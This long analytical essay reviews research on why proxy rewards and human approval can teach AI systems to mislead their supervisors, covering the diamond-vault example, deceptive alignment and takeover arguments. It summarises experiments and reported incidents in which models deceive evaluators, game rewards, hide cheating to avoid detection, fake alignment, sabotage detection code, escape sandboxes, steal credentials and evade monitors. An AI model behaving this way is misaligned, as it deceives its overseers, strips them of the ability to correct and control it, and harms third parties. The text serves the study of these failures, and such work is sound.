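*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard for a supervisor to find out what a more knowledgeable system knows by asking it. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and moving parts. One component predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people would rate best. Some sequences stop a thief, but others produce equally good footage while letting the thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

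The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, because otherwise it couldn't predict what a tampered camera will show. So the developers train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases that people understand well enough to label. Two kinds of reporter would do well on those cases:

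- The direct translator works out what the predictor represents about the world and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage, and gives that answer.

The translator reports what the model knows, while the simulator predicts what a person would say. They give the same answers in cases that people understand, so training on those cases doesn't favour either one. They differ only where a person would be fooled, which is where the supervisor needs help. If people make mistakes in the labels, training favours the simulator because it reproduces those mistakes. With 10 wrong labels in 1,000, the translator matches 990 and the simulator matches all 1,000.

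Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training will produce the simulator, only that they can't rule it out. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they treated a single plausible counterexample as enough to reject a proposal. *ELK prize results*, a follow-up, describes one such proposal and its counterexample. A human simulator ignores most of the predictor's internal state, so developers might reward reporters whose answers vary with that state. But a reporter could pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the explanations a person would find plausible.

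More cameras would also help, but Christiano and colleagues consider it unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

### The trap needs no hidden goal

Deceptive alignment is a separate idea that people often confuse with this one. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as a hypothetical scenario in which a system with its own aims behaves well so that its developers will trust it until it can act on those aims.

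| | Deceptive trap | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | None needed beyond habits that training has reinforced | Aims that conflict with the supervisor's |
| Behaviour in training | Bad, but looks good | Good, for strategic reasons |
| If the supervisor could see everything the system did in training | The problem would be obvious | Nothing would look wrong |

Better observation during training is therefore a remedy for the trap but may do nothing about deceptive alignment.

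Ngo and colleagues describe a case close to deceptive alignment. They define "situational awareness" as a system's ability to use what it knows about its own circumstances, such as that it is a model in training and what its supervisors are looking for. A system with this ability could behave as intended most of the time and exploit flaws in the feedback only where it predicts that nobody will notice. Ngo and colleagues distinguish this from deceptive alignment because the problem lies entirely in the system's behaviour during training. Simple selection can produce similar behaviour without any understanding. In a 2001 experiment they cite, simulated organisms evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards.

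They also warn that punishing bad behaviour can teach a system to misbehave more subtly. Suppose the installation agent knows ten ways to hide an error, and its supervisor can detect six. Penalties will eliminate those six, so the supervisor will detect no more concealment, but the agent may hide just as many errors using the other four.

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, imagines a company that trains a very capable model on many tasks using human feedback. The evaluators have biases and false beliefs, so the model sometimes gets more reward by telling them what they want to hear, like a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking. Cotra argues that the model would get the most reward by "playing the training game", which means looking as good as possible to the evaluators even when that conflicts with what they intended. Safety tests don't remove this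 incentive, because passing them is part of looking good.

While people are in control, the harm is limited to flattery and corner-cutting. Once many copies of the model are doing research that nobody can follow, seizing control becomes the best way to secure high rewards and to pursue almost any other aim. If the company punishes a failed attempt, the model may only learn to be more patient.

Cotra concludes that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, human feedback is enough to train such models, and companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra doesn't claim that the first and third conditions are true, but adopts them to show what stronger precautions would have to achieve.

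### Does training make a system want reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes the best-known objection to this reasoning. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to a reward, which need not involve thinking about reward. If people reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, they strengthen its habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later discover that a button delivers the reward, but it has no habit of seeking reward and so no reason to press the button. It even has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press the button instead of picking up rubbish.

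Turner disputes the common argument that training should eventually produce systems that seek reward because it selects for systems that earn it. By the same reasoning, evolution's selection for genetic fitness should have produced people who mostly care about fitness, but people mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training exercise is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

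This objection is strong against the claim that a model will seize control to secure its rewards, though Cotra argues that a model with other aims would have the same reason to seize control. The objection is much weaker against the trap. Suppose the installation agent happens to suppress an error message and the supervisor rewards the result. On Turner's own account, the reward strengthens the habit of suppressing error messages, even if the agent has no concept of reward.

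The objection does weaken the trap in another way, because Lang and colleagues' theorem is about policies that are optimal for the observed reward. Turner points out that the theorems guaranteeing that training finds optimal policies assume far more exploration than happens in real systems. Training can't reinforce behavior that the agent never tries, so an agent that already reliably shows its errors might never learn to hide them, even though hiding them would score higher.

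Turner's argument covers only methods that directly adjust a system's tendency to act, without planning against a model of the reward. A system like the vault's AI does optimise the score, because its designers built it to search for the plan that people would rate highest. Turner also expects capable systems to have some secondary interest in reward, and allows that training on many different tasks could strengthen reward-seeking because those tasks have reward in common. The post doesn't analyse how pretraining on text, the first stage of building today's language models, affects the argument.

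### Understanding, checking and early values

Another objection is that more capable models understand people better. Many failures of weak systems are misunderstandings, and these should become rarer. Ngo and colleagues themselves note that a model trained to follow requests benefits from knowing what people typically want. If the model is trying to do what its supervisor means, greater capability makes an imperfect reward less dangerous, because the model can fill in what the reward leaves out.

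Knowing what the supervisor wants and knowing what the supervisor will reward are closely related skills, and a capable model will have both. When the action the supervisor wants differs from the one the supervisor will reward, training favours the rewarded one. How much this matters depends on how often the two differ and how strongly a small difference in reward shapes behaviour. If the supervisor is right 99% of the time, the model loses very little reward by being honest, and a habit of honesty might survive. Neither the theory of informed oversight nor the vault example settles this, so it needs to be tested experimentally.

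A further objection is that checking work is often much easier than producing it. A person who couldn't write a payments module can notice that it charged a customer twice, and a computer can check a mathematical proof that took months to find. A supervisor might therefore be able to oversee systems far more capable than itself.

This is true of some tasks but not others, and a comment on the Arbital page gives a useful way to tell them apart. In the Sudoku example, the agent can prove that its work is good by revealing the rest of the solution, so the supervisor should require it to do so. In the example of secret messages in pictures, there can be a short proof that a picture is bad but not that it is good. Software has both kinds of property. The payments agent can show that the module handles a particular input correctly, but it usually can't briefly show that the code contains no deliberate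 weakness. For properties like this, the supervisor needs somebody with a reason to look for flaws.

The last objection is that a system's values may form early in training, when it is too weak to deceive anyone reliably and earns its rewards mostly by being useful. It would then already be trying to help by the time it could deceive. Turner similarly expects an agent's first values to attach to the task, and a sufficiently capable agent to resist changes to them. On this view, developers should keep the reward button out of reach until the system can understand what pressing it would do.

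This may be the most hopeful of the objections, but there are two reasons not to rely on it. First, supervisors make mistakes from the first day of training, and some of these, such as a weakness for flattery, take no sophistication to exploit, so a system's early habits may include pleasing people as well as helping them. Second, a system that protects its early values will protect the bad ones as well as the good. Quintin Pope adds, in a note to Turner's post, that an AI might want control of the reward button so that nobody could use it to change its values.

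### Does catastrophe follow in principle?

Several recent papers make stronger claims. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, cite a 2022 result that the best strategy for maximising reward, where feasible, is to take over the reward mechanism and protect oneself from interference. The result describes an ideal maximiser, and Turner gives reasons to doubt that training produces one. Bengio and colleagues base their case on the precautionary principle, that severe risks of unknown probability justify caution, and not on a forecast. They say it is "very difficult to ascertain the likelihood" of losing control of AI.

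Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that advanced AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies its objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and the search for the best settings stops early. The objective is also never quite what the developers meant. The model's actual goal therefore always differs from the intended one, and nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation will make that gap disastrous.

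The gap is real, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Maier and colleagues call the worst form of Goodhart's law the plausible default, citing the theorems of El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka. Those theorems show that the outcome depends on the tails of the error distribution and on how the errors relate to the goal, and in some cases the true result keeps improving. Not knowing which case applies is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the worst case the likely one. The step to loss of control also depends on an assumption, which Maier and colleagues state openly, that capable agents will tend to resist correction whatever their aims.

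Marklund and colleagues come closest to a proof. They compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent that acts at random is useless but harmless, like a robot that falls over and lies there. A superintelligent agent that pursues an arbitrary objective rearranges the world to suit it, and the result is probably terrible. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold that lies between the two. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true goal, and under their assumptions that minimum is

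$$\text{bits needed} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here v is the safety threshold on a scale where 1 is the best possible result, and ε is roughly what an agent achieves by optimising an arbitrary objective. The last factor is the KL divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities v and ε. The number p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. When p is small, any single good outcome the proxy might identify will probably turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to cover a great many alternatives.

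The size of the bound depends almost entirely on the inputs. With v at 0.5 and ε at 0.01, the KL factor is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. If p is one in a billion, it needs about 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes multiplied by millions or billions. For the KL factor alone to reach one terabyte, ε would have to be about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Describing one outcome completely may take a terabyte, but picking out an acceptable outcome takes far less if acceptable ones are at all common.

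The theorem also depends on the assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of every other, so that learning that one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and every outcome in a group has the same value. They argue that the requirement stays just as large, because each group should be about as hard to reach as any single outcome in it. That seems doubtful for groups that people care about. Making everything on a grid next year happen in one exact way is almost impossible, but keeping the lights on without anyone getting hurt is much easier. If a capable agent could bring about an outcome in some such group half the time, the bound in the example would fall to about 5 bits.

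These arguments also don't combine well, because Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that maximises its proxy perfectly, while Maier and colleagues start from the claim that training never produces one. An imperfect maximiser might still do great harm, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy will give better results than the starting point if the agent optimises it gently enough. They describe this as limiting capability, but the theorem limits optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the agent is pulled towards the proxy. Limiting that pressure would not have stopped the installation agent, whose problem was one extra command.

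### Measures kept out of training

If training corrupts the readings it uses, a supervisor can keep some readings out of training and use them only to check the result. For example, the software company might train its coordinator on test results and judge the finished system by six months of crash reports from customers.

The value of such a measure depends on how well it separates good systems from bad ones and on how common good systems are. Suppose half of all training runs produce an honest model, and a held-out test passes 90% of honest models and 10% of deceptive ones. A model that passes is then 90% likely to be honest. If the company trains on the test until 90% of deceptive models also pass, that probability falls to 50%, the same as without the test. But if only one run in a hundred produces an honest model, passing the test even before that training raises the probability from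 1% to only about 8%.

Training on a test is sometimes better than keeping it out of training. If training on an honesty test raised the share of honest models from 50% to 95%, the company would end up with a safer model but a useless test. The choice depends on whether training changes the system itself or only how it looks, and once the company has trained on the test, it can no longer use the test to find out which happened.

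A held-out measure also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the company discards each model that fails and tries again, it is selecting on the test even though it never trains on the test. If twenty deceptive models each have an independent 10% chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. Developers who read the results and adjust their methods also select on the test, but more slowly.

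In Cotra's scenario, the company holds some opportunities to misbehave out of training and tests whether the model takes them. The model passes every test, because a model with enough situational awareness behaves well whenever it might be in a test. A measure that differs in kind from the training signal, such as a record of what later happened to customers, is harder to satisfy by recognising the test. However, it takes longer to produce results, which would arrive too late for some harms.

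### Systems that stay uncertain about the goal

A more ambitious remedy is to avoid giving the system a fixed objective. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. The machine has to infer the goal from what the person does, and it treats any instruction or reward as evidence about it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed an influential version in 2016. Marklund and colleagues, whose theorem concerns objectives fixed in advance, also suggest that systems should keep learning people's preferences.

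A machine that is uncertain whether its plan is good for a person has a reason to let that person stop it. Suppose the plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −20, and the person can tell which. Going ahead at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting for approval is worth 7 on average, because the person will stop the plan if it is bad. A machine that shares the person's goal will therefore wait, and it will also try to keep its off switch working.

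This reason to wait weakens as the machine becomes more confident. At 99.9% certainty, going ahead is worth 9.97 and waiting is worth 9.99, so going ahead would be the better choice if the delay lost more than 0.02. If the machine's confidence is misplaced, the person loses this protection when they need it.

A machine may no longer have any reason to wait for a person's decision when it has information the person lacks. Suppose that even good plans sometimes produce an alarming log, so a sensible person stops 10% of them. If the machine is 99.9% certain that its plan is good, its expected payoff is 8.99 from waiting and 9.97 from going ahead. Bypassing the person would be right if the machine's beliefs were right, but the person can't check those beliefs and would see the same thing if they were wrong.

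Assistance games also require a model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. Lang and colleagues treat learning from human feedback as a special case of assistance, and their results show that a wrong model of the supervisor leads to wrong conclusions about the goal. Even a correct model can leave the goal undetermined, as it did for the agent that went on hiding its errors. They suggest looking for learning methods that act cautiously when the feedback leaves the goal ambiguous, and letting the person question the machine about what they couldn't observe. But the person would have to be able to trust the machine's answers, which is the same problem as in the vault example.

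Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. It would assign probabilities to many possible explanations of its data and weigh them together to produce each answer. It could serve as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the risk was too high. They expect more computing power to make such a system safer, because its training objective has a single best solution and extra computation brings the system closer to it.

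The proposal is a research plan, and people would still have to define harm. If developers trained the agent to get its actions past the guardrail, the estimated probability of harm would also become a proxy, and the agent would have a reason to find actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates.

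## What have experiments on AI models found?

Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces the deceptive traps that invented examples show are possible. Researchers have tested three parts of the argument: whether training on approval teaches models to mislead their evaluators, whether more capable models hack their rewards more, and whether a model that learns to hack in one setting starts to misbehave in others.

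### Does training on approval teach models to mislead evaluators?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment most often cited on this question, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long stories and the other to write programs. Each story question had two possible answers, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. To reward this model, they tried a reward model built for the task and a general one based on votes from a public chatbot comparison site. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests.

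People then judged answers to 250 questions for each task, without knowing whether the answers came from before or after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each story question. Ten engineering and computing students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
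|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models got hardly any more answers right. With the task-specific reward model, the readers did worse than chance. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, against 58% for the earlier model's program, but the evaluator accepted only the trained model's program.

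The experiment behind these figures had serious faults, which weaken its apparent support for the theory. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories off very early. About 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough text to determine the answer, and the reward model saw none of the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and was not specifically rewarded for doing so. When they reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

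Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they trained the newer model on truncated stories, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. However, that model learned very little. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, they found milder truncation, with about a third of the problem descriptions incomplete.

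According to the critique, Wen and colleagues regard limited information as part of the design, since real evaluators often can't check everything. That is a reasonable case for limiting what the reward model sees, because it stands in for a hurried supervisor, but it does little to justify withholding the story from the model that has to answer questions about it. The experiment shows how training can teach a model to persuade when it can rarely succeed honestly, but it is weak evidence about ordinary training.

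### Experiments in which the model could have been honest

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the danger is better established for feedback from users than from paid annotators. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. At that rate, a developer who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

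In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave an AI assistant facts that its customers couldn't see. In a simulated shop, a customer asked for a product with a particular feature. Depending on the scenario, the assistant's records showed that the cheapest of three products had the feature, showed that it didn't, or showed neither. The researchers ran 1,200 scenarios of each kind on Llama-3-8b, before and after training it for immediate user satisfaction, and a second AI model classified the assistant's claims.

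| What the assistant's records showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the records supported 73% of the assistant's claims that the product had the feature. After training, they supported 39%. The three cases were equally common, so if the assistant had claimed the feature every time, the records would have supported 33% of its claims. Liang and colleagues also measured the model's beliefs using multiple-choice questions. The model had not become much more confused about the facts, but its claims no longer followed its beliefs. The vault example predicts that this can happen when a supervisor rewards answers that sound good but can't check whether they are true.

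In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) made persuasion the goal of training. They turned 1,221 historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into games between a model playing the prosecutor and a model playing the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims it invented. Its reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction over three rounds. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 1,121 trials and tested them on the other 100.

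Against a juror who began with a 10% probability of guilt, the smaller prosecutor raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards. The larger prosecutor raised it by 37 points before training and 86 afterwards. Both also went from about one invented claim per game to more than six. After training, the smaller model invented evidence in 73% of games if it had trained against a neutral juror, and in nearly all games if it had trained against the sceptical one. In the installation example, suspicion protected the supervisor because the supervisor suspected the agent of hiding something. This juror instead doubted the defendant's guilt, which did not protect it from a prosecutor who invented evidence. The fabrication also carried over to two games that were not part of the training, one about selling houses and one about nutrition advice.

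Wei and colleagues found that the models did not always know that the claims they invented were false. When shown some of these claims and asked whether they were true, versions from later in training were worse at recognising them as false, even outside the game. Honest methods also seem to have been rewarded. Across 8,800 games, logical argument was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, as were misrepresentation, pressure and false information. The reward did not distinguish between these methods, so training could strengthen whichever the model found first.

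The experiment involved no people, and the same model served as juror and as auditor of the prosecutor's claims. The prosecutor was also rewarded only for persuasion, which is harsher than the mixture of rewards that developers use for an assistant. But the prosecutor had real evidence and could have persuaded the juror honestly, so the experiment avoids the main fault of the 2024 one.

The best compromise between honesty and persuasiveness came from combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for misleading ones. Teaching the models to detect invented claims did not reliably make them more honest.

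*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tests a different remedy, telling the model during training how strict its evaluator is and then using the model as though a strict evaluator were watching. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the average rate of wrongful agreement fell from 47.9% to 21.6%. When the strictness labels were randomly shuffled, the rate stayed at 47.6%, so the improvement came from the information in the labels. But the model learned to use the labels in only six of the nine training runs, and in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as the original model.

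### Misleading scores without deception

A bad proxy can also make a model fail in a way that users would easily notice, such as by leaving out the answer. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded only citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 test questions, the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7%. The model had learned to write until it reached the length limit, so it seldom gave an answer. The answers it did give were no less accurate than before, although there were only about 35 of them.

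An evaluator can also misjudge work when no model has been trained to satisfy it. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent revise a piece of work repeatedly and measured how each revision affected simulated users, whom the agent had no access to. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the rounds brought none or made things worse. A strong AI judge read the full text, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, but 44% of the revisions it accepted were harmful, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where success was visible in the work itself, the judge accepted no false progress. The study is a small pilot, but the contrast suggests that the judge's errors came more from missing information than from a lack of skill.

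Wahi describes a similar case in a production system that optimises its own prompts. One revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update went wrong in much the way the theory describes, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

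OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of the causes. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes they together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

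OpenAI's usual behaviour tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests the company ran before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it, which it later said was "the wrong call".

The trial with users was separate from training, but both the trial and the new reward measured whether people liked the answers, so flattery that raised one would probably raise the other. The expert testers were assessing something different, and their vague discomfort was the most useful warning. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems of this kind even when user trials look good. Several changes were made at once, and the published account does not isolate the effect of the ratings, so the case is not a controlled experiment.

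### Does reward hacking grow with capability?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings. The largest agents had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the setting.

| Setting | Proxies | True reward fell with size | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
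| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The video game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose control | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic simulation, the true goal was short journeys and the proxy was a high average speed. Small agents let their car join the motorway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents above a certain size parked the car on the slip road instead. Motorway traffic then never had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the parked car made no progress, so the average journey got longer. Pan and colleagues call this sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. It is a problem for supervisors because the behaviour of agents just below the critical size is a poor guide to what slightly larger ones will do.

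In the game Riverraid, by contrast, one proxy and the true reward generally rose together as agents got larger. The proxy rewarded an agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger agents flew better and survived longer, which also earned them more points. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

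Pan and colleagues use "optimization power" to cover network size, training time, the precision of an agent's actions and the quality of its observations. Training time is optimization pressure, while the others are closer to capability, and the two kinds can have different effects. In Riverraid, when the proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth flying, larger agents did not do worse on the true reward, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, more precise control alone lowered the true reward while the proxy score stayed about the same.

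These agents were tiny by current standards, and the researchers designed the proxies to be flawed. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of language model and found that the larger one exploited its reward model no more than the smaller one.

Most of the evidence on current language models comes from developers comparing generations of their own models. Some of these comparisons appear in system cards, which describe a new model's test results. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had a lower hacking rate than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on two measures (37.5% versus 45.0%, and 13.3% versus 24.0%). However, when Mythos Preview was compared before and after post-training (the stage that includes reinforcement learning), cheating on tasks had increased more than any other kind of misbehaviour.

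These findings are compatible because training can teach a model to cheat, and a developer can still reduce cheating from one generation to the next by repairing the training. A fall in the measured rate of cheating could also overstate the improvement. In one test, Mythos Preview may have held back a nearly perfect result that it had obviously obtained by cheating. It submitted a less suspicious one and reasoned explicitly about avoiding detection. If models often did this, the measured rate would fall because cheating had become harder to detect.

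Anthropic has also compared how recklessly its models behave in a simulated security exercise, based on a real incident, whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to the real world. The test also measures willingness to do harm to complete a task, which only partly overlaps with reward hacking.

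Anthropic thinks that changes to its training environments explain the improvement, and it found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced one of the relevant faults. In another post, it credits changes to its training data, environments and rewards with substantial improvements in alignment since Claude Opus 4.5.

Developers have reduced reward hacking while making models more capable, so capability alone does not determine how often models hack. But comparing model generations can't isolate the effect of capability, because each generation was also trained differently. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

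### Does learned hacking spread to other misconduct?

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its results worsened on tests unrelated to cheating. When they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, its reasoning included pretending to be aligned in about half of its responses.

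Standard safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. Most surprisingly, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced its other misconduct by 75% to 90%, though it still cheated more than 99% of the time. A likely explanation is that the model had been learning from its cheating to break rules in general, and that it no longer learned this when cheating was allowed.

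The remedy may be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment, so that a model seems safe until something in the context triggers it. Similarly, Bowen Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising visible signs of hacking can teach a model to hide it.

In 2026, Anthropic researchers ran a more realistic experiment with a much larger model. They trained an early version of one of the company's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew to be open to hacking, and called the result Hacker-Opus. In simulated security exercises, Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also tried to evade monitoring, and gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never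 launched an unauthorised attack in the same exercises.

The misconduct was narrower than in the 2025 study. Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or sabotaged research. The misconduct is hard to detect because many ordinary safety tests have no obvious grader.

The result also bears on Turner's objection that reinforcement learning need not make a system want reward. Hacker-Opus's written reasoning showed a strong desire to please the grader or get a high score, so training can produce something close to reward-seeking, at least when a wide range of tasks reward cheating. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that separate shortcuts may teach a model one transferable strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task and working out what will satisfy it.

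In both experiments, the researchers deliberately left the flaws in place, and in the first they also told the model about the hacks. The results show what can follow once a model hacks routinely, but not how often hacking spreads like this in training that developers have tried to protect.

### The incidents and release decisions of 2026

Some behaviour in these simulations resembles what happened on real systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises, and it later found a fourth. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

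In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, but stopped once it realised that its target was real.

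Anthropic first thought that Claude had believed its targets were part of the simulation, because Claude kept saying so in its reasoning. It later reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger clues that the systems were real, and the model carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and says that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. Anthropic also tested an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and found that it would have missed the incident because the reasoning misled it into classifying the environment as a simulation.

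The evidence that flawed rewards caused these incidents is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI, which had an incident of its own, pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The Hacker-Opus experiment makes reward hacking a plausible contributor, but Anthropic cautioned that it was not a confirmed cause, and not necessarily the only one, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Anthropic's investigation of the biased reasoning found no single root cause. Such reasoning appeared in training runs but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards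 were not directly teaching it.

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal described more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

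Neither report shows by itself that a proxy caused the behaviour. A reward for finishing tasks could teach a model to get around restrictions, but unclear instructions or habits picked up from pretraining text could have the same effect. The Hacker-Opus researchers could attribute the attacks to training because they could compare the model with an earlier version. Neither the shelved release nor the October disclosure includes such a comparison.

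## Do extra layers of supervision add to the error or contain it?

The software company's payments agent already works towards a proxy for a proxy, and a larger system might put several more levels between the company and the agent that writes the code. Each new level could distort the goal a little further, but it could also give someone a reason to catch the failures of the level below. Which effect is larger depends mostly on what information each level has besides the score it receives from above.

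### How errors multiply along a chain

Suppose five proxies descend from the true goal, G, and each tracks only the quantity directly above it, with a correlation of 0.9. If every quantity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then

$$M_k = 0.9\,M_{k-1} + 0.44\,\varepsilon_k, \qquad M_0 = G$$

where each ε is a new error, independent of everything higher up. The correlations multiply, so the second proxy correlates with G at 0.81 and the fifth at 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A company that picks the best of 1,000 outputs would get an average true value of 3.2 by selecting on G itself, 2.9 by selecting on the first proxy and 1.9 by selecting on the fifth. The layers slow progress, but more selection still helps, as it always does with independent normal errors.

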